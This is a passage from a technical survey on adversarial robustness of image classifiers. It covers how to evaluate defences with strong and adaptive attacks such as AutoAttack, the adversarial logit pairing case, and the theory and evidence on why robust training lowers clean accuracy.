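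TRADES is the better choice when the designer needs to adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy, or has unlabelled images, which can be used in its KL term without labels. If the only aim is higher robust accuracy, the early-stopping results give little reason to prefer TRADES to well-tuned PGD training.

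## Testing whether the defence works

A defence can appear strong only because the attack used to test it was weak. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers soon found that most proposed defences had been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. A careful evaluator specifies the threat model, runs strong multi-step attacks and AutoAttack, adds an attack designed to break the particular defence, and plots accuracy against the perturbation budget.

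### Fixing the threat model

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, nobody can say what result would refute a claim of robustness.

A defence's score depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so resisting them is a weaker achievement. Researchers often use them on ImageNet anyway, because its 1,000 classes include very similar dog breeds, and confusing two of those may not matter.

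Testers should assume the attacker knows everything about how the defence works. According to Carlini and colleagues, a designer may keep a value secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the model. New random numbers drawn for each input meet this standard. A fixed vector added to the network's output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

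The threat model shouldn't limit the number of attack steps, since hardly any real attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

### Running strong multi-step attacks

At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. A simple test of convergence is to double the steps and see whether accuracy drops. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying different step sizes, about ten random starts, and both targeted and untargeted attacks. Aiming at each wrong class in turn sometimes succeeds where an untargeted attack fails. Testing should always include attacks that were not used in training, because the network may have adapted specifically to the training attack.

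An image should count as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. Suppose two attacks each make the classifier mislabel 40 of 100 images, and 20 images are mislabelled under both. Accuracy is 60% under either attack alone, but the classifier labels only 40% of the images correctly under both.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack because even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines often tuned their attacks badly. Its four attacks use the same settings for every network:

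- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy and sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
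- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, using a linear approximation of the boundary between the correct class and each of nine wrong ones.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes and keeps those that help. It makes up to 5,000 queries and uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy depends on the scale of the raw scores. Suppose that the correct class has a score of 10 and the next two have 7 and 4. The cross-entropy is 0.051. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it and its gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this problem by dividing one gap between scores by another:

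DLR = −(correct score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example, the ratio is −3/6 = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. The targeted version replaces the highest wrong score with the target class's score and uses a slightly different denominator.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under each attack for Mądry's network and for three defences published in 2020 by Pang et al., Xiao et al. and Chan et al. The budget is 8/255 for every network except Xiao's, where it is 0.031.

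| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Chan | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |

Gradient-based attacks search much more efficiently when the gradients are informative, as they are for Mądry's and Chan's networks. On Xiao's network, Square Attack reduced accuracy more than any of the gradient-based attacks did, and FAB didn't fool the network on any additional images. An evaluation that used only one kind of attack would have badly overestimated at least one of these defences.

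For 48 of 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For networks that use randomness, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step. This reduced the accuracy of one such defence from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" presents AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Its settings are fixed, so it can't exploit weaknesses peculiar to one defence.

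### Adding an attack designed for the defence

An adaptive attack starts from the question of why existing attacks might fail on this particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* shows how much difference that can make. It examined nine uncertified defences from the 2018 ICLR conference, a leading machine-learning venue. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design made gradients useless to an attacker. The paper's attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially, using a different remedy for each cause:

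- **A step without a usable derivative**, such as some methods of cleaning the image. The attack runs this step normally but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If the cleaned image is close to the original, the attack can simply treat the step as if it did nothing.
- **Randomness.** The attack averages gradients over many random draws.
- **A long chain of computations** that makes gradients vanish or explode. The attack rewrites the input in terms of another variable, chosen so that it can bypass the chain.

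Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients.

A regularised network usually has none of these components, but training may have distorted its loss surface. Suitable attacks therefore include ones that use a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, search for much longer, or reuse perturbations computed on other networks. Carlini and colleagues suggest computing these perturbations on an undefended network of the same design and on a strongly adversarially trained one. They also recommend deliberately weakening the defence, which here means training with λ near zero. If the network still seems robust, something other than the penalty is probably interfering with the attack.

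*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes adaptive attacks on a set of defences, starting each time with a search of the defence's own paper for possible weaknesses. It warns that breaking a particular defence doesn't show that the underlying technique is worthless.

### Plotting the curve and checking the attack

A plot of accuracy against budget should extend until accuracy reaches zero. It shows how the network copes with larger perturbations than the designer expected, and it exposes many faulty attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients* and Carlini and colleagues recommend largely the same checks:

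| What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Accuracy reaches zero when the budget has no limit | The attack is faulty, because it could simply replace the image with one from another class |
| Accuracy never rises as the budget grows | The attack is faulty, because a larger budget permits every smaller perturbation |
| Multi-step attacks beat single-step ones | The longer search gets stuck or uses a bad step size |
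| White-box attacks beat black-box ones | The network masks its gradients |
| Gradient attacks beat random sampling | The gradient attack misses perturbations that chance can find |

Some claims of robustness can't be true, whatever attack was used to test them. At an l∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed the 10% expected from guessing. On MNIST, the typical l2 distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit is less than 9, so the typical perturbation needed to fool a classifier can't be larger than that.

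A failed check shows that the measurement is unreliable but not how vulnerable the network is, so the evaluator should then improve the attack. Mądry's MNIST network had 88.6% accuracy under Square Attack and 90.6% under the best gradient-based attack. Its gradients are therefore somewhat misleading, but the network still withstood both attacks on most images.

Passing every check doesn't prove robustness either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network. They warn that researchers had begun to treat the five warning signs in *Obfuscated Gradients* as a sufficient test, though they don't cover every case. Carlini's team likewise calls its own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient".

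### The case of adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing is a regularisation defence that seemed to work until other researchers ran a longer attack. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained on a mixture of clean and PGD-perturbed images and added a penalty on the difference between the network's raw scores, or logits, for the two versions of each image:

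λ · the average of ‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖², where f gives the raw scores.

The researchers trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, using 53 graphics processors for about six days. They reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks of up to 16/255, compared with 3.9% when training on the same mixture without the penalty and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. The reported figure was the lowest across eight kinds of attack, but none took more than ten steps.

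Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet models that Kannan's team had released. Using the team's own evaluation code, they found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 already reduced accuracy significantly. They then ran a standard PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps:

| Evaluation at 16/255 | Attack | Accuracy |
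|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | targeted, at most 10 steps | 27.9% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | targeted, up to 1,000 steps | 0.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | untargeted, up to 1,000 steps | 0.1% |

The targeted attack produced the label the attacker wanted on 98.6% of images. Plots showed that the penalty sometimes made the loss surface lower and bumpier near the original image. PGD therefore needed more steps but still succeeded.

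Kannan's team accepted the new result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from unreleased models. The re-evaluation therefore doesn't directly test the network behind the 27.9% figure, but it shows that the method can produce a network with almost no robustness, and that ten attack steps were too few to support the original claim.

If a regularisation defence relies on simulated attacks, the network can reduce the penalty by making the training attack fail, as it can in FGSM training. A small penalty alone is therefore not evidence of robustness. Croce and Hein cite *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) as further evidence that even PGD can greatly overestimate robustness.

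Engstrom's team points to two ways logit pairing departs from the min-max objective. It also trains on clean images, and its training attacks aim at particular wrong classes instead of maximising the loss. Clean images can't be the whole explanation, because TRADES uses them too, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was only about three points below the published figure. However, a 2025 study by Li and colleagues found that TRADES can mask gradients at some training settings.

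### Testing other kinds of attacker

A network can withstand the attacks it was trained for but fail against others. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that protection against one kind of perturbation can rule out protection against another.

In their example, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y most of the time. Each of d weak features is random with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of yη, where η is proportional to 1/√d. Take d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, and consider two simple classifiers:

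- **Using only the strong feature.** An l∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.04 can't change its sign. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can spend it all on this feature and turn +1 into −1.
- **Adding up the weak features.** For y = +1, the sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. An l1 budget of 2 lowers the sum by only 2. An l∞ budget of 0.04 lowers every feature at once and moves the average from 200 to −200, which reduces accuracy to about 2%.

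Combining the features can't solve the problem. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's error rates under these two attacks average at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They prove a similar but slightly weaker result for l∞ noise and small rotations or shifts, which can move the strong feature to a different position.

Real images may not behave like this simple model, but experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also showed a conflict. Networks trained against several kinds of attack usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained for each attack separately. An MNIST network trained against l1, l2 and l∞ attacks had only 52% accuracy under gradient-free attacks, partly because even multi-step training had masked its gradients for l1 and l2.

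An attacker may also combine methods. For a linear classifier, mixing two norm-bounded perturbations within a shared budget does no more damage than using the better one for each image, but mixing l∞ noise with a rotation can do more damage than either alone. The same pattern appeared in experiments on neural networks.

Physical and semantic changes are harder to describe with a norm. Kannan and colleagues expected real attackers on vision systems to use methods other than norm-bounded perturbations. For a defence meant to be general, Carlini and colleagues suggest testing random rotations and shifts, common image corruptions, and increasing amounts of Gaussian noise. An evaluator can try a large set of rotations and shifts one by one, so masked gradients don't prevent the evaluator from finding a weakness to them. Training on these changes would defeat the purpose of the tests. Passing the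 tests doesn't prove that a network is safe outside the laboratory, but a network that fails against small norm-bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

### RobustBench and newer tests

RobustBench ranks published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, at perturbation budgets such as 8/255 in the l∞ norm and 0.5 in the l2 norm for CIFAR-10. It admits only classifiers that generally have nonzero input gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation procedure on each input. This excludes many defences that AutoAttack would not test reliably. The benchmark has a separate ranking for common corruptions, but none for attacks that change only a few pixels.

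A single perturbation budget can also give a misleading ranking. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, estimate robust accuracy across the whole range of budgets with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. Suppose a network misclassifies one of four images without any attack, which counts as a distance of zero, and the other three need perturbations of 2/255, 6/255 and 9/255. Its robust accuracy is 50% at 4/255 and 25% at 8/255, and the same four distances give the accuracy at every other budget.

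They combined several such attacks, choosing how much computation to give each one by its performance on 17 networks, and tested the combinations on 13 others. With the largest allowance, their results at the standard budgets compared with AutoAttack's as follows:

| Norm | Networks on which the new combination was at least as strong | Average difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
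| l2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The largest gap was on an ImageNet network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had trained for l∞ robustness. Under an l2 budget of 3, AutoAttack gave 20.3% and the new combination gave 15.5%.

Rankings also changed with the budget. Under l2 attacks, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places, although some of this movement could come from budgets at which many networks score almost the same. The network that ranked first for l∞ was in the bottom half for every other norm. This approach can also save evaluators time. Further attacks can only lower a network's curve, so if a short test already puts a new defence below an established one at every budget, a longer test is unnecessary.

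All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so Scionis and colleagues say that their method can't reliably evaluate defences with obfuscated gradients. Square Attack or another gradient-free test is still necessary.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) automates more of the process with software that screens a network for masked gradients and then attacks it in several norms. On ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, accuracy averaged 23.5 points lower in the worst norm than in l∞, and it was lowest in l1 in every detailed profile. This agrees with the other evidence that l∞ scores don't carry over to other norms.

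The evidence for the screening is much weaker. The screening treats a large average input gradient as a sign of masking, but ordinary undefended networks also have large gradients. Talluri chose the screening threshold to detect at least 92% of 12 known cases and then reported a detection rate of 92%, so the figure doesn't show how well it would work on new networks.

### Attack scores and certificates

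Attack scores give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates, which are proofs for particular images, give a lower bound. The two bounds nearly meet for one MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested at an l∞ budget of 0.3. Its designers had trained it to be easier to certify and had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided.

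The gap is usually much larger for networks that weren't trained with certification in mind. Certificates cover only the tested images, norm and budget, so they don't guarantee how the classifier will handle the next image it receives. The software that produces them can also be wrong. Talluri describes a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

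## How much clean accuracy robustness costs, and why

Robust training usually makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. The drop varies with the dataset and the perturbation budget, and researchers disagree about how much of it is avoidable.

### Measuring the cost

Papers on robust training usually report a network's clean and robust accuracy, but seldom the accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) looked up this figure for 184 of the 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. In the table, the gap is the ordinary network's accuracy minus the robust network's clean accuracy, in percentage points. Direct matches compare identical architectures, while the others use a related architecture as a proxy because nobody had published ordinary-training results for the exact one.

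| Dataset and budget | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, direct matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, l∞, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, l∞, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 networks) |

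The CIFAR-100 average of 17.5 points is probably too high. The most robust network in that group has 75.1% clean accuracy, and Bunzel puts its gap at 20.2 points, which implies a baseline of 95.3%. That is the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a common architecture in this group, reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The direct-match average of 14.0 uses no proxies but covers ten networks.

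These averages describe published networks, which differ in more than adversarial training. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 networks in the l∞ group used extra training data, which can hide part of the accuracy loss. A few robust networks beat their matched baselines, but by at most 0.4 points, and those in the l2 group did so only against proxies. Someone free to choose any architecture gives up more accuracy, since the average gap to the best ordinary classifier of any kind was 12.0 points for CIFAR-10 in the l∞ norm and 17.9 for ImageNet.

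In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network at several l∞ budgets. With ordinary training, its clean accuracy was 92.2%.

| Budget | Clean accuracy, attacked images only | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, half clean and half attacked | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 90.1% | 69.1% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 88.3% | 55.6% |
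| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 84.7% | 37.6% |

When training used only attacked images, each doubling of the budget slightly more than doubled the loss of clean accuracy, from 2.6 to 5.7 to 12.6 points. Adding clean images recovered some of the lost accuracy, but at the largest budget robust accuracy fell by a similar amount.

Gradient penalties also lower clean accuracy. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031. PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5% and gave 43.5% robust accuracy under PGD-10. A gradient penalty lowered clean accuracy to 80.7% and gave only 21.3% robust accuracy, though a different penalty strength might have done better.

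### When robust training improves clean accuracy

In the early gradient-penalty experiments, Lyu's team and others instead reported slightly lower test errors, mostly on MNIST. Tsipras and colleagues later found a similar effect for small perturbation budgets. On MNIST, adversarial training with ε = 0.1 raised clean accuracy from 99.31% to 99.36%, while ε = 0.3 lowered it to 97.37%.

A mild penalty can help because it shrinks a model's weights, which reduces the effect of chance patterns in the training data. Suppose the true weight in a linear model is 1, and a small dataset gives an estimate of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average squared error is 1. Halving the estimate gives 0 or 1, which lowers the average squared error to 0.5. With more data, the estimate might be 0.9 or 1.1, with a squared error of 0.01. Halving it would raise the average squared error to about 0.25.

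*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) calculates this effect exactly for an l2 attacker and normally distributed features. When the model has more weights than training examples, adversarial training with a small or moderate budget lowers the clean error. With ten examples per weight, this benefit almost disappears, and the clean error soon starts to rise as the budget grows.

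Neural networks follow a similar pattern. When Tsipras's team trained on a small part of MNIST, the adversarially trained networks were more accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate. On CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, the initial advantage was weaker.

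### A conflict in the data

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the loss may be unavoidable, however much data the designer collects. Their theoretical example has the same structure as Tramèr and Boneh's. The label y is +1 or −1. One reliable feature equals y with probability p, and each of d weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1. An l∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can shift the mean of each weak feature to −ηy but can't change the sign of the reliable one. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sum of the weak features has the right sign 99.9% of the time on clean data and the wrong sign 99.9% of the time under attack.

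The theorem covers every possible classifier. If the clean error is at most e and the attacker's budget is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ e · p / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

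The multiplier comes from counting how often the two kinds of feature disagree. In clean data, the reliable feature points to the wrong label in 5 of every 100 examples, while the weak features still point to the correct one. The attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, so the two kinds of feature disagree in 95 of every 100 examples. The classifier can't tell which disagreements the attacker caused. To reach 99% clean accuracy, it can make only one mistake per 100 clean examples, so it can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of disagreements. Under attack, it is therefore right in at most a fifth of those 95 examples, or 19 of every 100.

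For a slightly larger η, Tsipras's team also proved that standard training gives a linear support vector machine over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes it ignore the weak features, and both accuracies are then 95%.

They looked for the same mechanism in a linear classifier that told 5s from 7s in MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training dropped them. Ordinary training on just the strongly related pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. This supports the mechanism for a linear classifier, but a deep network might find features in the same images that are both reliable and accurate.

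### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues reply that real images of different classes are too far apart for such a conflict. They measured the l∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. If that distance is more than twice the budget, an attacker can't turn both originals into the same image.

| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
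|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the claim of separation leaves aside a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images.

Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to every perturbation smaller than r. This classifier chooses the class nearest to the image, measuring distance to the set of all possible images in each class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the classifier chooses the same class.

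The proof requires the full set of possible images to be separated, but the measurements cover only samples, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The large distances in the table make this gap look less important than it is. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, even the two closest examples with different labels would typically be more than 4 apart, because there are so many noisy features. Twice the budget is only 0.12, so the classes would look extremely well separated, yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on that distribution. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that the full distribution isn't separated, because a normal distribution has no limits, but measuring a sample wouldn't reveal this.

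Human vision is evidence that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues observe in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) that designers usually choose perturbations people can't see, so people remain accurate under attack. But Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because machines use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision therefore doesn't rule out a small, unavoidable tradeoff at the highest levels of accuracy.

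### Too few examples

A robust and accurate classifier can exist even if the training data don't contain enough information to find it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes whose features follow normal distributions with opposite means. The noise level is chosen so that a single example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy.

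Suppose a dataset has two classes and 10,000 features. Each feature has a mean of +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite mean in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. The simplest learner multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average of the results as its weights, w. After one example, the typical margin on clean data is about 10,000, and clean accuracy is above 99.9%. But the weights also contain that example's noise, which increases ‖w‖₁. An l∞ attacker with ε = 0.25 lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, or about 10,200, so robust accuracy is slightly below 50%. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, so the attack lowers the margin by only about 5,400 and robust accuracy rises above 99%.

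The noise in the weights does little harm on clean data because its effects mostly cancel across features. The attacker chooses the sign of every change, so the effects add up. If the noise is as strong as it can be while one example is still enough to learn to classify clean data accurately, the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better, whatever model it uses. If ε is at most ¼d^(−1/4), which is 0.025 for 10,000 features, robustness requires no extra data.

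The result depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes a small perturbation, so training a robust classifier that rounds its inputs takes no more data than ordinary training. Most MNIST pixels are similarly close to one of two values, black or white, and adding a rounding step gave almost the best robustness then known on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

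Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a more extreme case. Each example has a set of features that are randomly +1 or −1, and a fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of them. One more feature also gives the label, but its value is tiny. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature and be right every time, but an attacker can set it to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 of the random features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set includes at most 1.2% of them, and the learner can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy is below 51%.

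The classes in this example are separated and a perfectly robust classifier exists, so the example reconciles the existence proof by Yang's team with Schmidt's argument about data. Real labels don't follow an arbitrary rule, so images should require much less data. Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the problem on CIFAR-10. The images vary too little along some directions to help a robust classifier, yet an ordinary network given only those directions still classified accurately.

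### How correct extra examples can raise the clean error

A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy more directly than it explains lower clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues connect the shortage to lower clean accuracy with an example in which adding correctly labelled data makes a linear model worse.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner chooses the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output of 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further from its true value.

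Whether this raises clean error depends on which inputs are common. The clean error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 if the second feature has ten times the variance of the first, but falls to 0.5 if the variances are equal. Perturbed training images can raise clean error in the same way, because they force the model to fit local details and may leave it with a poor fit elsewhere. Enough data removes the problem, because the examples then determine every weight.

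Experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled images. They also used an ordinary network to label 500,000 further images and included these in robust training, a procedure called robust self-training:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
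|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

With more training data, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarially trained and standard networks trained on the same images fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. This is good evidence that limited data causes part of the gap, but more than half of it remained.

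Work by Min and colleagues in 2020, which Raghunathan's team discusses, suggests how these results could be reconciled with those of Tsipras's team, who found that more data turned adversarial training's gain in clean accuracy into a loss. In simulations with small perturbations, the loss of clean accuracy first grew with the amount of data and then shrank to zero. When the perturbations were large enough to change the true answer, the loss remained even with unlimited data.

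### Noise and the definition of robust error

Linear regression also has a cost that no amount of data removes. Javanmard and colleagues show that if C is a model's average squared error on clean data, its error under an l2 attack is

C + ε²‖w‖² + 2√(2/π) · ε‖w‖√C.

Smaller weights reduce the attacker's influence but move the model away from the true rule. With unlimited data, the best compromise is to multiply all the true weights by the same factor. The table shows the effect when the true weights have length 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and ε = 0.5:

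| Share of each true weight kept | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 75% | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 25% | 1.56 | 1.83 |

Shrinking each weight to about half its size gives the lowest error under attack, and shrinking the weights further raises both this error and the error on clean data. As the training data grow, adversarial training approaches the best possible tradeoffs between the two errors, so the training method doesn't cause the loss of clean accuracy here.

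The drop in clean accuracy depends partly on how the loss treats attacked inputs. In regression, when the attacker changes the input, the true rule would give a different answer, but the loss still compares the prediction with the original one. Even a model that matches the true rule exactly is therefore penalised. In classification, a small change in the score does no harm unless it crosses the decision boundary, so the regression result doesn't carry over directly.

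In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues argue that the usual robust error has the same fault in classification, because it requires the predicted probabilities to stay the same under every change within the budget. Suppose an image has a true probability of 0.5 for each of two classes, and a permitted change raises the true probability of the first class to 0.9. A classifier that correctly reports 0.9 for the altered image receives a KL penalty of 0.51, while one that wrongly keeps reporting 0.5 receives none.

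Their alternative, called SCORE (self-consistent robust error), compares the prediction at each altered image with the true probabilities at that same image. A perfectly accurate model then has zero error. The true probabilities are unknown in practice, so the paper derives a bound. For measures of difference that obey the triangle inequality,

|R − V| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + V,

where R is the usual robust error and V measures how much the true probabilities change within the budget. Lowering R helps at first. Once R falls below V, lowering it further pushes up the minimum possible SCORE, because the model has become smoother than the truth.

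When every permitted change leaves the true label certain, V is zero and the two definitions agree. The argument therefore matters most for ambiguous images and large perturbation budgets, and probably explains little of the lost clean accuracy on clear photographs at 8/255. The paper's networks ranked at the top of RobustBench when the paper appeared, but they also trained on a million generated images, so the ranking alone doesn't show that the definition was the problem.

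### Costs that come from the training method

PGD training can also give lower clean accuracy than the data allow. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang and colleagues, it fitted 99.8% of the clean training images but only 83.5% of the test images. When they added dropout to TRADES with β = 3 on SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. If dropout can improve both, the network without it had not reached the limit of what the data allow. Part of the gain may come from dropout reducing robust overfitting.

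*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the avoidable loss of clean accuracy to particular training images. Using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the researchers picked out the images that the network classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Reducing the training perturbations for these images from 8/255 to 0.8/255 improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robustness. Reducing them for the other images severely damaged robustness. The researchers argue that full-sized perturbations of images near the decision boundary complicate the boundary without teaching the network anything that carries over to new images. The experiment supports this for one network and dataset.

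The same paper extends Schmidt's model to unlabelled data. It proves that roughly √d unlabelled examples can close the gap between the limits on clean and robust error, if a classifier trained on the labelled examples supplies their labels.

Changing fewer weights may also help. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) took networks trained on ordinary images and adversarially trained only about 5% of the weights, chosen for their large gradients under attack. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer trained this way was more robust to all four of their attacks than one with all its weights trained. They report a better balance between clean and robust accuracy, which they attribute to leaving the other weights at their original values. Reduced overfitting is another possible reason.

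### What the explanations predict

Several of these causes can operate at once. The main disagreement is about whether real images resemble the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues studied. Limited data could be a cause even if a perfect classifier exists, and a wasteful training method can reduce accuracy further, whatever the other causes. Nakkiran (2019) proposed another explanation, that a simple model may be able to represent an accurate classifier but not a robust one.

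| Cause of the cost | More data | Larger model | Smaller budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict in the data | no lasting help | no help | cost shrinks as weak features become safer to use |
| Too few examples | cost eventually shrinks | no help by itself | robustness needs fewer examples |
| Usual definition of robust error | cost remains | cost remains | cost shrinks as the true probabilities vary less |
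| Model too simple | cost remains | cost shrinks | a simpler boundary may be enough |

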